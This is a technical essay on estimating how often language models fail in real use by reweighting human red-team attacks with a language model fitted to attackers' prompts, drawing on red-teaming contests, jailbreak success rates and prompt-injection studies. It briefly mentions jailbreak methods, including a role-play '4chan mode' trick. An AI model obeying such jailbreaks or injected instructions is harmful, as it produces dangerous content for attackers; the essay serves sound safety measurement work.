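# Estimating deployment failure rates from human red-teaming with a language model fitted to the attackers' prompts

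## Reweighting failures that human testers found

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. Red-teamers of a language model write prompts, read the responses and change their approach until the model does something its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon or leaking a password. Some of these exercises are large. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

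Human red-teaming produces a list of prompts on which the model failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" because it shows that the failure can happen. The list doesn't show how often the failure will happen once ordinary people are using the model, which developers usually also want to know when deciding whether to release it.

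Some notation makes the missing quantity exact. Let x be a prompt, or a whole conversation up to the model's next reply. The deployment distribution p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary use. The failure probability f(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves when it receives x. It is a chance and not a yes or no because models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this quantity under the name "elicitation probability" and found many prompts where it is below 1% but above zero. The failure frequency is the average of f over the deployment distribution:

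F = Σ p(x) f(x)

### Why the attack success rate is not the failure frequency

Reports on red-teaming often give an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. One problem with this rate is that it depends on what counts as an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in the material the agents read. They held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. In the 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts worked, yet every model failed at least once on every behavior the attackers targeted.

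Retries also raise the measured success rate if a prompt needs to work only once to count. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, and Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a published attack that was scored this way. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, without any jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals). For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge.

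Better record-keeping would not fix the deeper problem that attackers choose prompts because they might work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on how the harm is elicited as well as on the model, so changing the elicitation method changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

OpenAI has published numbers that show how far apart the two quantities can be. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set failure rates on deliberately difficult prompts beside failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.4 the difficult prompts produced violent content 16.9% of the time and sexual content 6.7% of the time. In traffic the order reversed, with 13.7 violent responses per 100,000 turns and 110.2 sexual ones. So the difficult prompts overstated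 one category about 1,200-fold and the other about 60-fold. For non-violent wrongdoing they produced no failures at all, against 11.4 per 100,000 in traffic. No single conversion factor could repair this. Nor did the difficult prompts do well at the easier job of predicting whether a category would get better or worse from one model to the next: among categories whose real rate moved by at least half, they got the direction right 7 times out of 13. (These prompts came from users whose conversations had tripped earlier models, not from hired attackers, so the comparison is only an analogy. A red team's prompts are probably further from ordinary use, not closer.)

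Failure rates can also be estimated without the attackers, by testing the model on a random sample of ordinary prompts. Williams and colleagues recommend this, and it works well for common failures, but it is impractical for rare ones. Measuring a failure frequency of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about ten million samples, by the arithmetic in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Red-teamers find such failures far sooner. Reweighting is attractive because it would keep the failures they find and correct for how unusual their prompts are.

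### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard correction for a sample that comes from the wrong distribution. It needs one more quantity, the red-team distribution q(x), which is the probability that the exercise produces prompt x. This means treating the red team as a process that generates inputs with certain probabilities, rather than as a search for particular inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests the same change of view. The process is hard to define for a group of people, however.

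Suppose the exercise yields n prompts x₁, …, xₙ, each with distribution q. The estimator is

F̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. If a prompt is ten times as common in red-teaming as in deployment, a failure on it gets a weight of one tenth.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the exercise equals F. The proof takes one line. The expected value of a single term is

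Σ q(x) · f(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σ f(x) p(x) = F

because q cancels, and an average of n terms with expectation F also has expectation F. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas (2024), in *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods*, give the general version.

The cancellation requires that the red team could have written every prompt that causes failures in deployment. The sum on the left runs only over prompts with q(x) > 0, so these must include every x with p(x) f(x) > 0. This is the coverage condition. The red team can skip harmless prompts entirely without biasing the estimate.

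A single graded response can replace f(x) in the formula. The grade, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has expectation f(x), so the estimator stays unbiased, though it becomes noisier. Because n counts every attempt, the estimate needs a record of unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, and any ungraded attempt is a gap in the data. In the contest with 271,588 chats, for example, the organizers judged only what participants submitted.

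A self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It works even if p/q is known only up to a constant factor, because the constant cancels. However, Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas note that this version is biased. It also needs weights for the harmless prompts.

### An example with three prompts

A simplified example has only three possible prompts: A is an everyday request, B is a borderline one, and C is a working jailbreak.

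| Prompt | Deployment p | Red team q | Failure probability f | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.989 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.945 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0033 |

The true failure frequency is 0.010 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.002, or 0.2%. If the red team makes 1,000 attempts and grades one response to each, on average 200 attempts use A, 500 use B and 300 use C. The model fails on average in 50 of the B attempts and in all of the C attempts, so the raw failure rate is 35%, 175 times the true frequency.

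With the weights, the 50 failures on B add up to 50 × 0.020 = 1 and the 300 failures on C add up to 300 × 0.0033 = 1. Dividing the total of 2 by the 1,000 attempts gives a failure rate of 0.2%. The weights also correct C's share of the failures from six in seven, as in the red team's results, to half, as in deployment.

The estimate is also precise, with a standard error of about 7% of the true value. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary prompts would contain two failures on average, so an estimate from it would have a standard error of about 71%. The sample would have to be roughly a hundred times larger to match the 7%.

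But suppose nobody on the red team thinks of C, and 20% of the attempts go to A and 80% to B. The estimate then settles at 0.1%, half the true rate, however many attempts the team makes, and the team could not detect the error from its data.

### The number that people cannot supply

The calculation in the example requires the column for q, which is available when a program writes the test prompts. Kim and colleagues tested models on mathematics word problems with blanks for names and numbers. Their algorithm fills each blank at random, using a table of probabilities, and shifts those probabilities toward the values that caused mistakes. The probability of any finished problem is a product of table entries, so the weight is exact. In their best case they needed about 156 times fewer model runs than plain random testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs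 in Language Models*, also worked with a formally specified p and built q themselves. Other work fixes the prompt and samples rare responses from a second model whose probabilities are known, as in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

A person who types an attack produces no such number, and can't say how likely they were to write that message rather than one of the countless others they might have written. We also can't estimate the probability by counting, as we could in the three-prompt world, where C came up 300 times in 1,000, because real attacks of any length hardly ever repeat word for word. If each of the 50 tokens (word fragments) in a message had a probability of about 1 in 20, the whole message would have a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵.

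One alternative is to replace the human testers with a language model, which generates text by drawing each token from explicit probabilities. *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On scenarios from the hidden-instruction contest, it succeeded substantially more often than the human red-teamers had. However, its developers say that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. Those human discoveries are the most important to keep, because a machine attacker that never produces them fails the coverage condition.

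### The proposal

The remedy under examination here keeps the human attacks and fills in the missing column with a language model. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so one can feed it a red-teamer's prompt, read off the probability q̂(x), and use this fitted density where the formula calls for q(x):

F̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q̂(xᵢ)

The method comes in two versions. One fine-tunes a language model on attack transcripts, such as those that Ganguli and colleagues collected, to predict what red-teamers write. The other skips the fine-tuning and takes the likelihood from a base model, which is trained only to predict text and has not yet been turned into an assistant. The base-model version takes less work and needs no transcripts for training, but it uses no information about this particular red team. It assumes, perhaps wrongly, that text that is probable in general is also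 probable as an attack.

In either version q no longer cancels exactly, and the estimate is off to the extent that q̂ differs from q on the prompts that cause failures. The misfit on a prompt x is log(q(x)/q̂(x)), which is positive where the language model's probability for the prompt is too low. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An error of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.72, and 2 nats is a factor of about 7.4.

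Averaging the misfit over prompts from the red team gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖q̂) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/q̂(x))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Fine-tuning lowers it, since the usual training loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on q. But the KL divergence can be low even when the fit is poor on some prompts. Suppose that in the three-prompt world the fitted probabilities are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 instead of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the misfit on C is 1.1 nats, so each failure on C would count three times as much as it should. The Alignment Research Center raises the same worry about modeling a network's internal activity: KL divergence is an average, so a model can do well on it by capturing typical behavior while missing the rare cases that matter.

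The numerator of the weight, the probability of one specific attack under p, also has to be estimated. A developer has plenty of real conversations, but these are samples from p and don't directly give that probability. In practice, the developer fits a second language model to ordinary traffic, and its errors enter the weight alongside those of q̂.

Outside researchers do not even have the sample. The best-studied substitute is WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of them and compared the failure rates with those in production. For three GPT-5-series models, the predictions were within a factor of roughly three on average. In the six categories most connected to agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out long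 tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The study tested WildChat as a source of typical conversations, and using it to score a single strange prompt would be harder.

A literature search in December 2026 found no published study that fits q̂ to human red-team attacks, uses it to estimate a failure frequency, and then checks that estimate against real use. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method as future work. For failures too rare to appear in their simulated traffic, they propose skewing the sample toward misbehavior and then correcting for the skew. The evaluators would choose the skew themselves, so they could know q instead of estimating it.

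## What distribution human red-teamers draw their prompts from

The Alignment Research Center views a red team as a random process because a team that usually finds nothing could still have a small chance of success worth estimating. The Center's worked examples use distributions given by a formula, such as a bell curve with a chosen mean and spread, but nobody has a formula for the prompts a group of people will write.

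For human red-teamers, the probability of a prompt has to mean how often it would turn up if the exercise ran many times, and that depends on what may change between runs. If the same people type the same n attacks every time, q is 1/n for each of those attacks and zero for everything else. The estimator is then the chance that a user sends one of those n prompts and the model fails on it, which is a lower bound on F but usually a very weak one. If each run instead recruits new people from the same pool, q spreads over everything such people might write. Both are proper distributions, but they give the same failure different weights. So q is defined only once we specify which parts of the exercise are fixed and which can vary.

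Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing such a description before measuring anything. Theirs includes a criterion for success, a distribution over the attackers' goals, and the conditions of the exercise, including the attackers' resources and information. But evaluators do not always get the distribution they intend, and the importance weight must use the one they actually got. For example, one published jailbreak study included ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

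### The probability of a conversation

Many attacks take several turns. Suppose an attacker has sent three messages and the model has answered two of them, so that x is the conversation just before the third reply. The probability of reaching this point with attacker a and instructions i is a product:

P(i) · P(a | i) · w₁ · m₁ · c₁ · w₂ · m₂ · c₂ · w₃

Here w₁ is the probability that this attacker, under these instructions, writes that opening message, m₁ is the probability that the model gives that first reply, and c₁ is the probability that the attacker then continues. The later terms are defined the same way, each conditional on the conversation so far.

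Different people could have produced the same conversation, so q(x) adds up this product over all attackers and instructions. The model's replies depend on the text and not on who typed it. That makes m₁ and m₂ the same in every term of the sum, and they can move outside it:

q(x) ∝ m₁ m₂ · Σ P(i) P(a | i) w₁ c₁ w₂ c₂ w₃

(The missing constant is the average number of user messages per conversation, which converts the probability of reaching x into a share of all turns. It is easy to count.)

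Ordinary users produce conversations in the same way, with their own habits and with the deployed model's reply probabilities m′₁ and m′₂. The importance weight therefore splits into a model part and a human part:

p(x)/q(x) ∝ (m′₁ m′₂)/(m₁ m₂) × (users' part)/(attackers' part)

If the same model answered in both cases with the same sampling settings, the model part equals 1 and only the human part needs to be estimated.

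This no longer holds if the red team's model runs at a different setting. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 2 these become 0.67 and 0.33. A reply that takes the less likely word at ten such points would then appear about 165 times as often in the conversations of a red team working at temperature 2. A new system prompt or a later version of the model has the same kind of effect. A developer can usually calculate the correction from the probabilities its own models assign to replies, but outsiders who have only a chat window can't see those probabilities.

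Sampling settings also change f. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests on Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed and gave a small chance of success to others that had almost none. These changes cancel in a plain average, but they might not cancel in one weighted by how often users send each prompt.

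The decision to stop causes a different problem. Suppose an attacker repeats a prompt that makes the model fail one time in ten, and stops at the first failure. The last reply in every such conversation is a failure, so grading only last replies gives f = 1. Grading every reply gives the correct rate of 0.1. An analyst should therefore treat each turn, rather than each conversation, as a separate x.

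### Anthropic's crowdworkers

The 38,961 attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* are the natural data for a first attempt at fitting q because Anthropic released them and described in detail how it collected them. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make an AI assistant misbehave. Most conversations lasted one to four turns.

About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging some 620 each, while everyone else averaged about 28. The sum over attackers in q is therefore mostly a sum over those 50 people, and the distribution could have looked quite different if a few of them had stopped early. The attackers were also unrepresentative of users. Among the 115 who answered a demographic survey, nobody was under 25, and two thirds had a degree, about twice the national share.

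All the red-teamers worked from the same basic instructions. The researchers asked them to be creative, keep each attack to a single topic and avoid obvious profanity, and suggested four topics to try. One was asking for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank, so bank robbery probably comes up more often in this dataset than in another red team's, and much more often than in ordinary use.

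The researchers assigned people at random to twelve models, made up of four types in three sizes, without telling them which model they had. Random assignment should give the opening messages the same distribution whichever model received them, so an analyst could pool them to estimate w₁. Later messages respond to what the model said and can't be pooled so freely. Even the opening messages may still differ between models, because the two most heavily safeguarded types must have joined the exercise later, when some attackers had already had practice. Those types relied on a scoring model, and the researchers needed attacks to train it, so nearly half of all attacks, 17,739, went to a single model.

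The reply terms do not cancel here, because after each message the participant saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave attackers twice as many chances to get a harmful reply, but it also means the replies in the transcripts are not ordinary samples from the model. If a single reply is harmful with probability 0.1, at least one of two is harmful with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A conversation with two harmful replies is then 1.9², or about 3.6, times as common as it would be if the model had answered once each time, and an analyst who cancels the reply terms anyway will give it 3.6 times too much weight. Also using the recorded third reply as the grade makes the failure probability too high by another factor of 1.9, which brings the total error to a factor of about 6.9.

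Running the model again on each conversation would fix the grade. The earlier replies are harder to correct because the released records omit the replies that participants rejected. They are harder still to correct for models that used rejection sampling, where the system drew 16 replies, kept the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful, and had the participant choose the more harmful one. The probability of a reply in these transcripts depends on how it ranks against the 15 others, so it can't be calculated from the language model's own probabilities alone.

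The recorded grades are also noisy. Three reviewers graded a sample of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale of success, and their agreement with each other and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Collapsing the scale to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

The dataset has known gaps in coverage. The models were trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attacks asking for malicious programs. In their own testing, they got one model to produce offensive material through role-play, by telling it to enter "4chan mode", but the crowdworkers' attacks included none of this type. Perhaps q is not exactly zero for such attacks, and a large enough crowd would have thought of them eventually. The proof of unbiasedness would then hold, but the estimate would still be too low in almost every run and far too high in the rare run that included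 such an attack.

### How instructions change the attacks

Anthropic tried one set of instructions, so its data cannot show how different the attacks would have been under another. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied on 13 dimensions. Some organizers named no particular harm, while others supplied a taxonomy with definitions. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

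They then ran an experiment with language models as the attackers instead of people. They had a model rewrite the instructions from five real human exercises, including Anthropic's, for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making the poison ricin. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them automatically against each of five target models. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

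| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| General / medium / specific description of the harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without definitions of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of detail is the most secure of these, because the researchers varied it themselves. The examples and definitions came with the original texts. Only two of the five texts had examples and only two had definitions, so other differences between the texts could explain those differences in results. The kind of harm mattered about as much as the choice of target model. In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the harm moved the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model moved them by 1.31. The main patterns held when a stronger model wrote the attacks. It is not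 yet known whether people respond to instructions in the same way, and Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

The experiment matters for q because f is a property of the target model. With the target and its settings fixed, instructions can change the success rate only by changing the prompts. But two exercises could have the same success rate and almost no prompts in common. For physical harm, going from the general description to ricin lowered the rate from 14.6% to 12.5%, and presumably multiplied the share of prompts about ricin many times over. The importance weight for a ricin prompt depends on that share.

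### Attacks that depend on earlier attacks

Importance sampling is usually described with independent draws from q, but a red-teamer's prompts are not independent, because red-teamers reuse what worked. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used a template that asked for an insulting term for X starting with the letter Y, and varied X and Y. Most participants earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so a quick template raised their hourly pay.

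Paying attackers for success produces a different kind of repetition. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and offered up to $15,000. Pay depended on how many of ten fixed questions about dangerous weapons and materials an attacker got the model to answer. Someone who finds a trick that works on one question therefore has an incentive to try it on the other nine.

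Organizers also create dependence between prompts. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises and found that some ran in rounds, where early results determined what the red team examined next. Crowdsourced teams had limited time and tended to stay with risks where harmful output was easy to produce, whereas subject experts had more time and explored different risks. Attackers may also copy each other, so a jailbreak that one participant posts online can reappear, slightly reworded, in hundreds of later attempts.

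None of this biases the estimate by itself. Let qⱼ be the distribution of the j-th attack before the exercise starts, allowing for whatever learning and copying may happen by then, and let q̄ be the average of these distributions over a fixed number n of attacks. With q̄ in the denominator, the expected estimate is

(1/n) Σⱼ Σₓ qⱼ(x) f(x) p(x)/q̄(x) = Σₓ p(x) f(x) = F

This works because expectations add even when the terms depend on each other. The coverage condition now applies to q̄, so for each failure, it is enough that one attacker could trigger it at one stage of the exercise.

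Dependence between attacks by the same person makes the estimate less precise than it would be if all the attacks were independent. The 50 prolific crowdworkers made about 620 attacks each. If the weighted results of any two attacks by the same person had a correlation of 0.05 (an illustrative figure), the standard formula for clustered samples would multiply the variance by 1 + 619 × 0.05, or about 32. Some 31,000 attacks would then carry as much information as fewer than 1,000 independent ones, and an analyst who ignored the clustering would report a standard error between five and six times too small.

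Attackers adapt to the model they are attacking, which limits how a developer can reuse their attacks. Single-message attacks on last year's model can still be used to test this year's, because their distribution is still the old q̄ and only f has to be measured again. But the attackers were looking for the old model's weaknesses and may never have tried what breaks the new one. Longer conversations also contain the old model's replies, so the reply terms no longer cancel.

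### Filtering and duplicates

An analyst often works from a published dataset that differs from the full record of the exercise. If the publisher keeps attack x with probability g(x), the published attacks have a distribution proportional to q(x) g(x). The density in the weight must be that of the attacks the analyst averages over, after all filtering.

In the Anthropic data, one cluster of 916 attacks tried to extract personal information. Before the release, the researchers removed every conversation that matched a pattern for items such as addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. They published the pattern, so anyone can check what it matches. The pattern could match the model's reply as well as the user's message, so an attack was more likely to be removed if it had worked. An estimate of how often the model gives out personal information would therefore be too low, and reweighting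 the remaining conversations can't restore the missing failures.

If the analyst removes duplicates before fitting the model but not before computing the estimate, the fitted probabilities won't match how often the red team used each prompt. In the earlier three-prompt example, the red team's 1,000 attempts used A 200 times, B 500 times and C 300 times. Keeping one copy of each gives all three a fitted probability of one third. Weighting the original 1,000 attempts with those probabilities gives an estimate of 0.24% instead of the true 0.2%. The error is small because the three counts are similar. A template that someone used hundreds of times would lose nearly all its fitted probability, and its failures would count for far too much. According to Anthropic's documentation, many of the template attacks are redundant with one another, so they are obvious candidates for removal.

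Some collections contain only the attacks that worked. In the example these would be 50 on B and 300 on C, so a perfect fit would give B a probability of 1/7 and C a probability of 6/7. If the analyst counts all 350 as failures and applies the weights, the estimate is 1.1%, which is the share of users who send B or C, the only prompts on which the model could fail. This estimate is too high because B usually doesn't work. Running each prompt again and grading the new response brings it back to 0.2%. With fresh grades, a list of successes can therefore be enough, without the record of failed attempts that the original estimator needed. The density must then describe the successes rather than the whole exercise.

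### A mixture is still a distribution

A supporter of the method could grant these complications but argue that they change nothing essential. The proof of unbiasedness requires only that the average q̄ be a distribution, and it is one because it is a mixture of the prompt distributions for different people, instructions and stages of the exercise.

That reply is correct, but the proportions in the mixture are specific to one exercise. Suppose that in the three-prompt world experts write C in 60% of their attacks and crowdworkers never do. If each group writes half the attacks, C has a probability of 30%. If experts write only a tenth of them, it has a probability of 6%. An analyst who fitted a density to the balanced exercise and applied it to the one with fewer expert attacks would give every failure on C a fifth of its proper weight, even though neither group's habits had changed. Similarly,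 there is no reason to expect a density fitted to Anthropic's crowdworkers from 2021 and 2022 to describe the contestants who attacked AI agents in 2025, because they were different people with different goals, attacking a different kind of system.

Even within one exercise, the mixture can cover either the people who took part or everyone the organizers might have recruited. In the first case, each participant's share of the attacks is known, and the dataset's anonymous participant numbers show who wrote what. The fitted model then has to estimate what else each person might have written, from hundreds of attacks for some people and a couple of dozen for most. The second case describes a repeat of the exercise with new people. There is less evidence for it, because the amount of evidence depends on the number of people, and about 50 people wrote most of the text. To test whether a fit extends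 to new people, an analyst has to hold out all of a person's attacks together.

If organizers assign several sets of instructions at random with known probabilities, they don't need to estimate P(i). They can also use the same model and settings as in deployment and show one reply at a time, so that the reply terms cancel. The w terms, which describe what a given person types next, remain unknown whenever people are free to write their own attacks.

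## Fitting a language model to attack transcripts and scoring prompts with it

A language model can learn the missing w terms from transcripts, along with the c terms, which give the chance that a person continues after a reply. The closest existing example, *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), models ordinary users instead of attackers. It trained a model called UserLM on WildChat to write the user's side of a chat, so that developers could test assistants on simulated people. The same method should work on attack transcripts with a few changes, most of them needed because UserLM was meant to produce realistic messages, while an importance weight requires accurate probabilities.

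### Preparing the transcripts

An analyst first has to decide what x is. The easy choice is a person's opening message. No model reply has influenced it, so w₁ is the only term to estimate. But the resulting failure frequency covers only replies to opening messages, so it excludes an attack that takes three turns to set up. To include such attacks, x must be the whole conversation up to a reply, and the fitted model must learn how people respond to what the assistant writes.

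Naous and colleagues turned each conversation with K user messages into K + 1 training examples. The first K train the model to produce one user message each, given everything before it, and the last trains it to produce an end-of-conversation token after the final reply. Their 343,951 training conversations became 1,047,930 examples.

These examples include the assistant's replies only as context, so the model never has to predict them. This suits the importance weight, which usually needs a fitted model only for its human part.

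The context should also include whatever the organizers fixed before the conversation began, such as the written instructions or an assigned topic. If they used several sets of instructions, the fitted density is the average of q̂(x | i) over the sets i, weighted by how often they used each one. The context can omit the attackers' names. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of human text as a mixture over possible speakers, in which the conversation so far narrows down who is speaking. A model fitted without names learns this mixture directly, provided that each attack counts once in training. Capping the number of attacks per person might make a better simulator, but it would change the mixture.

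Anything written after the conversation ended should also stay out of the model's context, which makes UserLM's method unsuitable here. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o read each complete conversation and summarize what the user wanted, then gave UserLM the summary as context. The summary makes a simulator easy to steer, but it also reveals much of what the user is about to type. It lowered the larger UserLM's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on unseen WildChat users from 5.60 to 4.33. The difference is 0.26 nats per token, which makes a 50-token message about 400,000 times as probable. This higher probability is conditional on a description of the message. To recover q̂(x), the analyst would have to average over every goal a red-teamer might have had.

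Labeling conversations by their outcomes also ties the fitted model to the assistant in the logs. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping assistant that can recommend an item people buy 80% of the time or one they buy 20% of the time. In the logs it recommends each equally often, so half the conversations end in a purchase. A simulator conditioned on "bought" or "did not buy", with the labels drawn at their logged rates, will still buy half the time from a new assistant that always recommends the better item, when the true rate would be 80%. Tagging red-team transcripts as "successful attack" would cause the same kind of error, because the tag depends partly on the old model's weaknesses.

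### Splitting by person and keeping duplicates

Naous and colleagues identified users by country and a scrambled form of their internet address. Within each country they put 90% of users in the training set and 5% each in the validation and test sets, so that nobody's conversations appeared in two sets. Red-team data should likewise be split by attacker, since a prolific attacker's template would otherwise appear in both the training and held-out data and make the fit look better than it is.

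A single split is unreliable with only a few hundred attackers. Five percent of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers is 16 people, and the result could depend on whether they include one of the 50 most prolific. Cross-validation would help. The analyst divides the people into perhaps ten groups and trains ten models, each without one group, then scores every attack with the model that did not train on its author. This also avoids scoring a prompt with a model that may have memorized it. The method needs only a modest amount of computing. The larger UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, took 227 hours to train on four graphics processors. Anthropic's dataset has about a ninth as many conversations, so each of the ten models might take a day on the same hardware.

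The UserLM recipe also removes near-duplicates, which is wrong for this purpose. Naous and colleagues removed them because they did not consider them natural user behavior, but one template appeared in as many as 81,196 of the original 478,498 conversations, or about 17%. If the cleaning left one copy, a model fitted to the cleaned data would learn a frequency some 65,000 times too low. An analyst who wants probabilities should keep the duplicates in training and rely on the split by person to keep the test fair.

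### Starting from a base model

Naous and colleagues fine-tuned both base models and assistants, and found that base models were better starting points. On PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from an assistant reached a perplexity of 27.25, compared with 14.92 or less for the one fine-tuned from a base model. The 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from an assistant did better than the larger one, with a perplexity of 18.45.

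A likely reason is that assistant training pushes a model away from the way people write. Kang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants made from them on five collections of dialogue. In all six pairs for which they give full results, the assistant had higher perplexity on the human messages in every collection. For Qwen3-14B on one set of chatbot conversations, perplexity on human messages went from 3.4 to 11.7, while perplexity on the model's own output fell from 6.2 to 2.0. So assistant training had concentrated probability on text in the assistant's own style. The loss on human messages rose by 1.24 nats per token, or 25 nats on a 20-token message. (The assistants also received an instruction to act as the user, which the base models did not.)

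Not all later projects have followed this advice. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to WildChat starting from an assistant. It worked well for training better assistants, but that does not require accurate probabilities. Estimating a density does, so the perplexity comparison is more relevant here, and it favors the base model.

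### From token probabilities to the probability of a prompt

To score a prompt, the analyst runs it through the fitted model and reads off the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The probability of the message is the product of these numbers and of the probability that the message then ends, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*. In practice one adds logarithms, because the product is too small for a computer to store reliably:

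log q̂(x) = Σ log q̂(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log q̂(end | t₁, …, t_T)

Here t₁ to t_T are the message's tokens. Suppose someone sends "How to pick locks" and each word is one token. The table gives made-up probabilities from a model fitted to attacks and one fitted to ordinary traffic.

| Token | Attack model q̂ | Traffic model p̂ |
|---|---|---|
| How | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| to | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| pick | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
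| locks | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (end of message) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The importance weight is the ratio of the products, 0.1. Without the end token, each product would be the probability that a message starts with these four words, even if it continues, and the weight would be 0.067. The error is small here, but it is larger for prompts that one group tends to stop after and the other tends to continue.

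For a longer conversation, the analyst adds up the scores of all the user's messages. A model trained like UserLM can produce the end-of-conversation token where the next message would start, so the probability of a message's first token already includes the chance that the person carried on. The c terms therefore need no separate calculation.

Dividing the sum by the prompt's length gives the wrong importance weight, because the weight depends on the probability of the whole prompt. Researchers often divide to get perplexity, which makes texts of different lengths comparable. In the example, the perplexities are 17.6 and 27.8, and their ratio is 0.63, while the correct weight is 0.1. The gap widens quickly with length. A 20-token prompt and a 200-token prompt can both have a perplexity of 10, yet their probabilities are 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻²⁰⁰.

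### One string, many tokenizations

The formula assumes that a message corresponds to a single sequence of tokens, but a model can usually produce the same text through many different sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, with which a model could write "cab" as cab, ca+b, c+ab or c+a+b. The probability that the model writes "cab" is the sum of the probabilities of these four sequences. Standard software scores only the default tokenization, which is the one the tokenizer produces when it reads the text. Those scores can add up to less than 1 over all possible texts, because the model gives some probability to the other sequences.

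Cao and Rimell (2021) argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* for estimating the full sum over tokenizations. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for ordinary prompts. The abstract of *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under the Llama 2 vocabulary, and the paper proves that the general problem is #P-hard, which means it has no known efficient solution. Researchers instead sample some of the tokenizations and reweight them, which is importance sampling again, but with a sampling distribution they know exactly.

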